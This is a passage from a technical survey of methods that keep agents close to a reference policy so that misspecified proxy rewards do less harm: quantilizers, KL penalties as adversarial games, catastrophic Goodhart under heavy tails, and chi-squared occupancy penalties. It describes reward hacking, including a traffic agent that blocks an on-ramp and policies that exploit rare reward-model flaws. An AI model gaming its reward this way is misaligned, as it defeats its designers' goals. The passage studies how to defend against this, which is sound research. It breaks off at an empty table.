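| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.875 |

The lowest limit is 0.875, the value we found by hand. States 2 and 3 both give this limit, and they are the two states where the adversary places a cost.

Standard algorithms solve a linear program with rational data exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the input. Finding an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP is also a linear programming problem, so in this sense quantilizing is no harder than maximising. Kosoy posted both this exact method and an approximate one on LessWrong on 12 April 2018. The approximate method builds the policy by binary search, one state and action at a time. However, the number of states can be enormous. If each state records 20 yes-or-no facts, there are already about a million possible states.

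The adversary's problem is a linear program too. It chooses the costs C(s) and an upper bound V(s) on what the agent can earn from each state, and minimises the average of V under ζ₀, subject to its budget and to

V(s) ≥ (1 − λ)(R(s) − ηC(s)) + λ · the sum over t of T(t|s,a) · V(t), for every s and a.

In the example, V is 1.75 for states 2 and 3, and half of that, 0.875, for the start state.

Kosoy uses this program to show how the game value depends on the data. The minimum lies at a corner, where enough constraints hold with equality to determine V and C. Solving those equations gives a ratio of polynomials in the data. There are only finitely many sets of constraints, so the value is a continuous function made up of finitely many such ratios. In the example, the value is 1.5λ − 0.1 for λ ≤ 0.2, where the agent copies σ, and 2.25λ − 0.25 for larger λ.

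The value therefore converges as λ approaches 1 if σ is a fixed stationary policy. The value lies between the lowest reward minus η and the highest reward, so the last of these ratios can't grow without limit. In the example it converges to 2. The value of an ordinary MDP also converges, for the simpler reason that a single deterministic policy is optimal for every λ close enough to 1, whereas the best policy in Kosoy's game may keep changing.

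### Unknown environments and fallible advisors

The linear program requires the transition probabilities and the reference policy's occupancy measure. In 2018, Kosoy announced plans to relax these requirements by extending quantilization to an agent that has to learn how its environment works, and by replacing the known reference policy with an advisor whose behaviour the agent learns as it acts. Kosoy also hoped to cover continuous states and partially observable environments.

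Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, made progress on the first two problems, but without quantilizing. The main difficulty is *traps*, states that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Suppose that in one environment action *a* earns 1 at every step, while a single use of action *b* leads to a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out by trial and error.

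Kosoy's agent can ask an advisor to act in its place. It considers a finite number of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, picks one at random according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it asks the advisor to act.

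The paper proves an upper bound on the agent's *regret*, the difference between its expected value and that of the best policy for the true environment. The bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − λ)^(1/4) as λ approaches 1, so making 1 − λ 10,000 times smaller makes the bound 10 times smaller. The proof requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and that in every state it has some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

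The 2018 plan was to drop the sanity condition by quantilizing relative to the advisor. The agent could then have an advisor that occasionally falls into traps, and its regret bound would include a term proportional to how often that happens. The plan would also measure regret against the value of the quantilization game, since a quantilizing agent can't be expected to match the best policy. The 2019 paper keeps the sanity condition and measures regret against the best policy. It takes the reward function as given, so it doesn't protect against errors in the proxy. It also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

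In later discussions, Kosoy returned to quantilization as a way to limit the risk that an AI corrupts its source of information about what its user wants. The AI quantilizes over a short period, with the user's policy as the reference, and ranks its options by how likely the user would consider success to be at the end of the period. If the user's policy leads to corruption with probability ε, the AI's policy does so with probability at most ε/q. For ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1, that is at most 1 in 100 per period, and the risk adds up over successive periods. Kosoy offered this only as proof that a safe strategy exists; the AI Kosoy proposed would instead look for the best strategy that meets a safety constraint.

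*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, still describes the problem of traps as open. It points out that the known efficient methods for learning to act in an MDP assume that the agent can undo every transition, and that this is obviously false in the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible.

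## KL-regularised policies: an adversary who pays for the costs it sets

In the quantilizer game the adversary has a fixed budget, so the agent's penalty depends on the largest density ratio in its strategy. Many practical methods for keeping an agent close to a reference policy, including the usual way of training language models, instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio. This penalty also corresponds to a zero-sum game, in which the adversary can set costs of any size, but its payoff is reduced by an amount that grows exponentially with their size.

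### The KL divergence and the convex conjugate

The KL divergence of a strategy ξ from the base distribution ζ is

KL(ξ‖ζ) = the sum over actions a of ξ(a) · log(ξ(a)/ζ(a)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive when they differ, and infinite if ξ uses an action that ζ never takes. A KL-regularised agent maximises

E_ξ[U] − (1/β) · KL(ξ‖ζ),

where a smaller β means a stronger penalty.

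This penalty stays small when an agent takes actions that are very rare under the base distribution, as long as it doesn't take them often. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and the agent takes it one time in 100. The density ratio is 10,000, so the penalty in the quantilizer game would be 10,000η, but the KL divergence is about 0.08.

To find the adversary behind the penalty we need the *convex conjugate*. For a convex function f, this is the function

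f*(s) = max over x of (s · x − f(x)).

The line of slope s that touches the graph of f meets the vertical axis at −f*(s), so f* describes f by its tangents. If f(x) = exp(x), the maximum of sx − f(x) is at x = log s, and f*(s) = s · log s − s. Under mild conditions, taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function. The KL divergence consists of terms of the form s · log s, so we can write it as a maximum over costs, minus a penalty that is exponential in those costs.

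### The free-energy game

Ortega and Lee found this game while studying bounded rationality. In their model, an agent with limited resources for planning starts from a prior policy and incurs a penalty for departing from it. They call the agent's objective the *free energy*, a term from statistical mechanics. It is the same as the KL-regularised objective above.

In the game, the agent picks ξ and the adversary then picks a cost C(a) for each action, which may be negative. With the scaling that Brekelmans and colleagues use, the agent solves

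max_ξ min_C { E_ξ[U − C] + (1/β) · (E_ζ[exp(βC)] − 1) }.

The last term is the adversary's charge for the costs it sets. For an action with a base probability of 0.1 and β = 0.5, a cost of 2 adds 0.34 to the charge, a cost of 4 adds 1.28 and a cost of 8 adds 10.7. A negative cost raises the action's score and subtracts from the charge.

For a fixed ξ, the adversary can treat each action separately. It maximises ξ(a)C(a) − ζ(a)exp(βC(a))/β, and setting the derivative to zero gives

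C(a) = (1/β) · log(ξ(a)/ζ(a)).

It therefore lowers the score of every action that the agent takes more often than ζ does, and raises the others. With these costs, exp(βC) is the density ratio. The mean of that ratio under ζ is 1, so the charge is zero. The agent loses E_ξ[C], which is exactly KL(ξ‖ζ)/β, so the game and the regularised objective are the same problem. (Ortega and Lee scale the charge differently, which shifts every cost by the same constant and leaves the agent's strategy unchanged.)

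Ortega and Lee also prove that at equilibrium the agent is indifferent between all the actions that ζ can produce, whereas a quantilizer is indifferent only between the actions it uses. If the agent never took some action, the adversary could raise that action's score without limit, since this would earn a refund and lose nothing. The agent would then want to switch to it. So the agent uses every action, and U(a) − C(a) equals the game value v everywhere. Substituting C = U − v into the adversary's formula gives

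ξ(a) = ζ(a) · exp(β(U(a) − v)),

and since these probabilities add up to 1,

v = (1/β) · log E_ζ[exp(βU)].

As β approaches zero, the agent imitates ζ and v approaches the average score under ζ. As β grows, the agent comes closer to maximising the score and v approaches the highest score.

With the ten equally likely actions scored from 1 to 10 and β = 0.5, v is 7.25:

| Action | Agent's probability | Cost | Score after the cost |
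|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.396 | 2.75 | 7.25 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 1.75 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.75 | 7.25 |
| 7 | 0.088 | −0.25 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 0.054 | −1.25 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 0.004 | −6.25 | 7.25 |

The agent's expected score is 8.53 and its penalty is 1.28. The quantilizer that plays actions 7 to 10 has nearly the same expected score, 8.5, but its KL penalty is 1.83, so it guarantees only 6.67 in this game. In the quantilizer game with η = 0.8, the quantilizer has the higher guarantee, 6.5. The KL-regularised agent guarantees only 5.36 there because it takes action 10 almost four times as often as ζ does.

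Other convex penalties also correspond to adversaries. In portfolio theory, for instance, an investor subtracts a quadratic risk penalty from the expected return, and Ortega and Lee translate this into an adversary that incurs a quadratic penalty of its own.

### The errors a KL penalty covers

A designer who wants to know which errors the agent can withstand needs an uncertainty set, which a price doesn't provide directly. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary does just as well if it pays nothing but has to choose a cost (a reward reduction Δr, in their notation) that satisfies

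E_ζ[exp(βC)] ≤ 1.

The charge for such a cost is zero or less. The adversary's gain net of the charge is at most KL(ξ‖ζ)/β, so the cost itself can't take more than that from the agent. The worst-case cost (1/β) · log(ξ/ζ) meets the condition with equality, so the restriction doesn't reduce the adversary's maximum gain. Brekelmans and colleagues associate their robust sets with particular policies, but the condition for a KL penalty contains only ζ and β, so it defines a fixed uncertainty set, as in the template game, and the lower-bound proof applies. If E_ζ[exp(β(U − U*))] ≤ 1, the agent's expected true payoff is at least v.

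The adversary in this game can offset losses with gains, as in Carey's robust reward problem, but only to a limited extent. Because exp(βC) stays positive however far the adversary raises the other actions' scores, the cost of a single action can't exceed (1/β) · log(1/ζ(a)). This limit is 4.61 in the ten-action example, which rules out the earlier swap of 1,000 between actions 10 and 1. An agent that always takes action 10 is therefore guaranteed 5.39, slightly less than the 5.5 from imitation.

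Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set of rewards the adversary can choose when there are two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a uniform base distribution. With a strong penalty, β = 0.1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.507. The adversary can trade one reward against the other almost one for one, so the boundary of the set is nearly a straight line. With a weak penalty, β = 10, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.953. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.06 and raises the other's by 0.24, so both are worth 1.04. Neither reward can fall by more than 0.07, and the boundary is nearly a right angle. The slope of the boundary at the worst-case point gives the ratio of the agent's two probabilities.

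Their other illustration is a grid world in which an agent gets 5 for reaching a pill, loses 1 for stepping in water and gets nothing otherwise. The regularisation penalty applies separately in each state, and the expected future reward of an action replaces U. In the state just left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. It must balance its changes within each state and can't offset a loss in one state with a gain in another. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents with several values of β and checked that, after these changes, each agent was indifferent between its actions in every state. The agents with the strongest regularisation penalty withstood the largest reductions but had the lowest regularised value. This confirms the derivation in a case with several steps, though it tests only the reward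 changes the theory predicts, not errors from a badly specified reward.

### When the proxy is too high on average

The condition on the costs is stricter than it may look. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

exp(β · E_ζ[C]) ≤ E_ζ[exp(βC)] ≤ 1,

and therefore E_ζ[C] ≤ 0. A proxy that overstates the true objective on average, even by a little, falls outside the set. So does a proxy with unbiased errors, because the first inequality is strict whenever the errors vary. In the table above, the costs average −1.75 over the ten actions.

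We can cover such a proxy by lowering the bound. Let

κ = (1/β) · log E_ζ[exp(β(U − U*))].

Subtracting κ from the error at every action gives a cost that just satisfies the condition, so E_ξ[U*] ≥ v − κ. The agent's strategy doesn't change, because a constant shifts all scores equally.

κ depends on how the errors are spread as well as on their average. If the proxy overstates all ten actions by 0.8, κ is 0.8 and the bound is 6.45. If it overstates one action by 8 and is right about the rest, the average is still 0.8 but κ is 3.70 and the bound is 3.55. Even if the overstated action is action 10, the agent's true payoff is 5.36, so the bound is pessimistic here. A quantilizer with η = 0.8 guarantees 6.5 in both cases. A designer who can estimate only the average overstatement should therefore prefer the quantilizer.

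A designer who knows more about the errors can use κ to choose β. Suppose each of the ten scores stands for many actions, and the errors at each score are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Then κ is 2β:

| β | Game value v | κ | Bound on the true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.48 | 0.5 | 5.98 |
| 0.5 | 7.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 8.16 | 2 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 8.92 | 4 | 4.92 |

A weaker penalty always raises v, so we cannot use v alone to decide how weak the penalty should be. The bound is highest for β between 0.5 and 1.

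### Entropy or divergence

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward *entropy*, H(ξ) = −Σₐ ξ(a) log ξ(a), which is higher when an agent spreads its probability more evenly across actions. If ζ is uniform over n actions, then KL(ξ‖ζ) = log n − H(ξ). Adding H(ξ)/β to the expected reward then gives the same best strategy as subtracting KL(ξ‖ζ)/β, because the two objectives differ only by the constant (log n)/β. Yet researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how robust that strategy is.

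Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the entropy-regularised objective equals the worst-case expected reward over a set of altered rewards. In the one-step case, the set consists of the costs for which

the sum over a of exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1.

With two or more actions, every cost in this set is negative, so every reward in it is higher than the one the agent trained on. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust for its own training reward. They also report, with some surprise, that stronger regularisation makes the set smaller. They add that a larger set isn't always desirable, because an agent that has to withstand everything may do nothing.

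Brekelmans and colleagues attribute these conclusions to the missing base distribution. Once the condition averages over ζ, the original reward belongs to the set, the adversary can lower some rewards, and a stronger penalty enlarges the set.

The two results differ only in the allowance κ. For any number κ, positive or negative, the agent earns at least v − κ against every cost with (1/β) · log E_ζ[exp(βC)] ≤ κ. The KL version sets κ to zero, and the entropy version sets it to −(log n)/β. In the ten-action example, the entropy version guarantees 11.85, which is more than any action scores. This guarantee is valid, but it applies only if the true scores are far above the proxy's. Both theorems describe the same strategy correctly, but only the KL version helps a designer who worries that the proxy is too high.

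Eysenbach and Levine's experiments don't distinguish between the interpretations. On four simulated control tasks, they evaluated policies under the worst-case reward from their set, and only the entropy-regularised policies did well. But entropy-regularised training maximises the expected worst-case reward, so this result mostly confirms that the training worked. In another test, a robot arm pushed a puck that the experimenters displaced partway through, and only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient handled larger displacements. This is consistent with stronger regularisation making an agent more robust, although the experimenters disturbed the environment and not the reward.

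Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, express the adversary's costs in terms of state values instead of the agent's probabilities, and Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the two expressions agree at the optimum. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start with a robust set and derive the regularisation penalty from it. The set they associate with a KL penalty limits each action's reward separately. It is smaller than Brekelmans and colleagues' set but has the same worst case.

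### The KL penalty in language-model training

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a base language model and fit a reward model to human judgements of its answers. They then train the language model to maximise the learned reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the base model. The reward depends only on the finished answer, and the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token (piece of text). So we can treat a whole answer as one action and apply the one-shot game, with the base model as ζ and the learned reward as U.

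The guarantee then depends on κ for the base model's answers, which is hard to estimate because the largest errors dominate an exponential average. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 40 points too high, while all the other scores are right. The average overstatement is only 0.00004, but at β = 0.5, κ is 12.4. As with η, a small sample would almost certainly miss such an answer.

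For some errors κ is infinite. A random quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if Pr(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, that is, if exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. The average of exp(βX) is then infinite for every positive β. If the reward model's overstatement is heavy-tailed under the base model, no KL penalty, however strong, gives a guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy scores of the base model's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score, however high, and any positive limit on the KL divergence from the base model, however small, some policy meets both. Such a policy raises the probability of a score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The answers scoring above t then contribute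 at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, so that the average is 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | Agent's probability | Agent's average score | KL divergence |
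|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, exceeding 1,000 one time in 100 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

In the second row, the agent behaves like the base model in all but one answer in 100,000. If its extreme scores come from errors and the true values are light-tailed, then in the limit its expected true value is no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

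The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still raise the true value. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold it near a target, as some do. Once the reward is large, an agent with limited divergence gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers.

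### How light the tails have to be

Light-tailed errors give a finite κ, though some do so only if the penalty is strong enough. For an exponentially distributed error with mean 1, κ is finite for β below 1 and infinite for β of 1 or more. Kwa and colleagues state that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This result requires the regularised objective to have a maximum at every β, so it applies to normal errors but not to exponential ones.

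Independence matters more in practice. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers with true values between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet almost all the answers with extreme scores are ordinary ones with large positive noise, so selecting for still higher scores doesn't produce excellent answers. The lower bound v − κ holds without independence, but it can't guarantee an improvement when selection produces none.

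To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short answers generated by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores were also close to normally distributed, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. The researchers then searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so even a weak KL penalty would outweigh that gain.

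This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two reward models, but a search can cover only a tiny share of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. The tests also measured rewards, not errors. If the rewards are light-tailed, heavy tails wouldn't explain why earlier experiments found that true performance falls when training goes too far from the base model. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depend on the true value, for instance because answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked.

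### Ways around heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues' remedy is a bounded or light-tailed reward. Programs that learn Atari games, for example, often train on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Similarly, clipping U keeps v finite, but κ depends on U − U*, which can still be heavy-tailed if some answers are disastrous under the true objective.

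A limit on the density ratio covers more errors. A quantilizer multiplies the average overstatement by at most 1/q, and best-of-N sampling by at most N, so both have a guarantee whenever that average is finite, even if the tail is heavy. The chi-squared penalty, discussed in the next section, needs only a finite variance. In the example with probabilities 1/x³, the average and variance are both finite, so these methods would rule out the policies in the table.

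These limits prevent large losses but don't make a noisy proxy useful. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples from the base distribution conditional on the score exceeding a threshold, as a quantilizer does when no scores tie at its cut-off. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises.

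### Measuring the protection from behaviour

In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, Ortega (2026) extends the free-energy game from the KL divergence to the wider family of *f-divergences*, which average a convex function of the density ratio. Ortega also proposes using an agent's behaviour to infer how much protection it has, without knowing which penalty its training imposed.

The method multiplies all the scores by a factor t between 0 and 1 without changing the penalty, lets the agent respond, and records its average score on the original scale. The mean of these average scores over all t equals the game value. In the ten-action example with β = 0.5, the average score is 5.5 at t = 0, 7.37 at t = 0.5 and 8.53 at t = 1, and the mean over all t is 7.25, the game value v. Small changes to individual scores then reveal the costs the agent is hedging against. Ortega used the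 method to recover the game value for simulated agents with three different penalties, and also applied it to a small neural network and a kernel regression.

The method assumes that the agent acts as though the same penalty applied at every value of t. Knowing v also doesn't establish that the agent can withstand the true error. Ortega warns that if the error is outside the protected class, the loss could be arbitrarily bad.

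However, the bound can still hold when the error is outside the class. E_ξ[U*] is at least v exactly when the average error under the agent's strategy, E_ξ[U − U*], is at most KL(ξ‖ζ)/β, which is 1.28 in the example. If the proxy overstates action 10 by 8, the average error is 3.17 and the true payoff is 5.36, well below v. If it overstates action 1 by 8, the average error is 0.04 and the true payoff is 8.49. Both errors have the same size and the same distribution under ζ, and both are outside the class. Ortega also argues that, for errors in general, size matters less than whether they affect actions the agent tends to take.

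A developer could therefore test a trained model by having people judge a sample of its answers and comparing the average overstatement with the penalty. Ortega names misspecified rewards as a case for this kind of test but doesn't carry it out. The test would miss the policies in the heavy-tail table that depend on one answer in 100,000, unless the sample were large enough to include such an answer.

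## A proxy reward known only to correlate with the true one

To get a guarantee from a quantilizer or a KL penalty, a designer has to estimate how large the proxy's errors are. Often the designer knows only that the proxy correlates with the true reward. For example, nobody can say by how many points average traffic speed overstates the value of a short commute, but the two rise and fall together in ordinary driving. A correlation coefficient measures this tendency and is enough to define a game.

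### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually picture some range of behaviour and pick a score that tracks their goal within it. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base distribution ζ. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

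E_ζ[P · T] = r, with r > 0.

In a sequential problem, ζ is the reference policy's occupancy measure over state-action pairs. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The condition on r rules out scores that were never reasonable proxies, such as −T. The reference policy sets the threshold, so an agent with mediocre results hasn't hacked its reward if it still beats that policy. The proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches.

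In a traffic simulator, for instance, a learning agent controls a few cars among human drivers. Its proxy reward is the average speed of all cars, and its true reward is a short average commute. The two correlate under a standard model of human driving. An agent trained on average speed stops its car permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely, but the cars stuck behind the agent never arrive.

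### The chi-squared penalty

Write L(a) = ξ(a)/ζ(a) for the density ratio. The *chi-squared divergence* is its variance under the base distribution:

χ²(ξ‖ζ) = E_ζ[(L − 1)²] = E_ξ[L] − 1.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when an agent takes rare actions. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, the two policies have KL divergences of only 0.15 and 0.0003, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

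Let m = E_ξ[P] be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

E_ξ[T] ≥ (1/r) · (m − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The proof uses P − rT, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward under ζ, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from ζ to ξ changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under ζ times √χ². So m − r · E_ξ[T] is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

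The agent should therefore maximise m minus √(1 − r²) · √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm for this *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization*, or ORPO. A proxy with a higher correlation needs a weaker penalty. The bound applies only if the agent stays within the states and actions that the reference policy uses, since χ² is otherwise infinite.

They also prove that no penalty of the usual kind on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in every sequential problem. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures increases with this drift. For a chatbot trained on single answers, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

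### An adversary who chooses the true reward

ORPO's bound holds for every true reward with the given correlation, but it isn't the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate that worst case by letting an adversary choose the reward. The agent solves

max_ξ min_W E_ξ[W],

where W may be any reward with E_ζ[W] = 0, E_ζ[W²] = 1 and E_ζ[W · P] = r. Fixing the mean and variance only sets the units, so the agent's payoff is its improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations of the true reward.

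The payoff is an average under ξ, but the constraints are averages under ζ. A *change of measure* puts everything under ζ:

E_ξ[W] = E_ζ[L · W].

The adversary's problem now has a Lagrangian, with one multiplier for each constraint:

E_ζ[L · W − λ₁ · W · P − λ₂ · W − λ₃ · W²] + λ₁r + λ₃.

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero at each action gives

W = (L − λ₁P − λ₂)/(2λ₃).

λ₃ has to be negative for this to be a minimum. The three constraints determine the multipliers. Because L has mean 1 and P has mean 0 under ζ, the constraint on the mean gives λ₂ = 1. The constraint on the correlation gives λ₁ = m − 2rλ₃. Substituting both leaves

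W = rP + (L − 1 − mP)/(2λ₃).

The expression in brackets is the part of the agent's departure from ζ that doesn't follow the proxy. It is uncorrelated with P and has variance χ² − m². For W to have variance 1, 2λ₃ must equal −√(χ² − m²)/√(1 − r²), so the worst-case reward is

W* = rP − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − mP)/√(χ² − m²).

The adversary has to respect the correlation, so it leaves rP alone. It uses the remaining variance to lower the actions that the agent favours more than a straight-line response to the proxy would. Averaging W* under ξ gives the agent's objective:

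guarantee = r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The set of rewards the adversary can choose from isn't convex, because averaging two different rewards in it lowers the variance. The adversary's solution is still a global minimum, because the adversary is minimising a linear function over a sphere. Because the payoff is linear, replacing the set with its convex hull wouldn't change the guarantee.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues turns this into a lower bound. If the true reward belongs to the adversary's set, and the policy never enters a state or takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, then the policy improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least the guarantee. As in the quantilizer game, the agent has no guarantee if it does enter such a state or take such an action.

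### Ten actions with a correlation of 0.6

The ten equally likely actions have proxy scores from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.87, so action 10 has P = 1.57. With r = 0.6, √(1 − r²) is 0.8.

| Strategy | m | χ² | ORPO's bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 10 | 1.57 | 9 | −1.389 | −1.107 |
| Actions 7 to 10, equally often | 1.04 | 1.5 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
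| Probability rising linearly from 0 on action 1 to 0.2 on action 10 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.213 | 0.383 |
| Probability rising linearly from 0.02 on action 3 to 0.23 on action 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.253 | 0.397 |

The quantilizer that plays actions 7 to 10 is now far from the best strategy. Against it, the adversary gives actions 1 to 6 the values −1.74, −1.07, −0.41, 0.26, 0.92 and 1.58, and actions 7 to 10 the values −0.88, −0.22, 0.45 and 1.11. These ten values have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, so the adversary may choose them. The last four average 0.115, as the formula predicts. The adversary exploits the sharp cut-off by giving the highest value to action 6, just below it, and a below-average value to action 7, just above it.

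A strategy whose probabilities rise in a straight line with the proxy offers no such opening. If L = 1 + cP, then

E_ξ[T] = E_ζ[(1 + cP) · T] = c · r

for every true reward in the set, so there is no penalty. The slope c can't exceed 0.638, or action 1 would have a negative probability, and 0.638 · 0.6 = 0.383. This strategy improves on the base distribution for any positive r, so a designer could use it knowing only that the correlation is positive. The agent can do slightly better with r = 0.6 by dropping actions 1 and 2 and using a steeper slope, which incurs a small penalty but raises the guarantee to 0.397, the game value.

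We can also write the formula with angles. Let α be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between L and P under ζ, and let β be the angle whose cosine is r. Then

guarantee = √χ² · cos(α + β).

This is positive only if α + β is less than 90 degrees, so the density ratio's correlation with the proxy must exceed √(1 − r²). ORPO's bound is positive under the same condition, so the exact calculation never certifies a policy that ORPO's bound doesn't, although it gives a higher value and can rank policies differently. In this example, the strategy that maximises ORPO's bound has an exact guarantee of about 0.38, close to the best.

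### When the agent can't follow the proxy in a straight line

The ten-action agent can choose any distribution, but most agents can't because they don't control everything that produces the correlation. Suppose a chatbot gets easy and hard prompts equally often and can give a long or short answer to each. The proxy gives 3 points for an easy prompt and −3 for a hard one, then adds 1 for a long answer or subtracts 1 for a short one. The true reward gives the same points for the prompts but adds 1 for a short answer and subtracts 1 for a long one.

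If the reference model gives long and short answers equally often, the correlation is 0.8. Yet the chatbot can't choose its prompts, and any change that raises its proxy reward lowers its true reward. If it always gives long answers, it loses 0.32 standard deviations of true reward, exactly the worst case given by the formula. It gets its best guarantee by copying the reference model.

A high correlation across a whole data set doesn't mean an agent can safely gain anything from the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r below 1, there is a problem in which some policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. For every such r, they also construct problems in which the policy with the highest bound has a positive bound and is optimal under the true reward.

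### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in five environments:

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short average commute |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Includes it |
| Glucose | Low cost of insulin | Low health risk to the patient |
| Chatbot | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters |
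| Tomato gridworld | Watered tomatoes, plus a sprinkler square where all tomatoes appear watered | Watered tomatoes |

They trained each policy with five random seeds and several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. The chi-squared column uses occupancy measures over states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
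|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty hacked its reward, while every policy trained with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat the reference. In the glucose task, most of the gain came from penalising occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy also reached −48.9. The choice of divergence mattered more in the gridworld, where the KL penalty on occupancy reached only 6.86. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on state occupancy did best, at −10.24.

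These results assume that the designer can choose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, but a designer who could do that routinely wouldn't need a proxy.

### Tests of the max-min policy

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. They chose r without looking at the true reward, by training a policy for each of several values of r and keeping the policy with the best expected worst-case return. Their baselines were ORPO and a version of ORPO with a better-trained estimate of the density ratio. For the chatbot, they also tried an ensemble of reward models.

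The worst-case returns below are in standard deviations of the true reward, so copying the reference policy would score 0. They exclude states and actions that the reference policy doesn't visit, where the worst case is unbounded.

| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO, better estimate | Max-min | Linear max-min |
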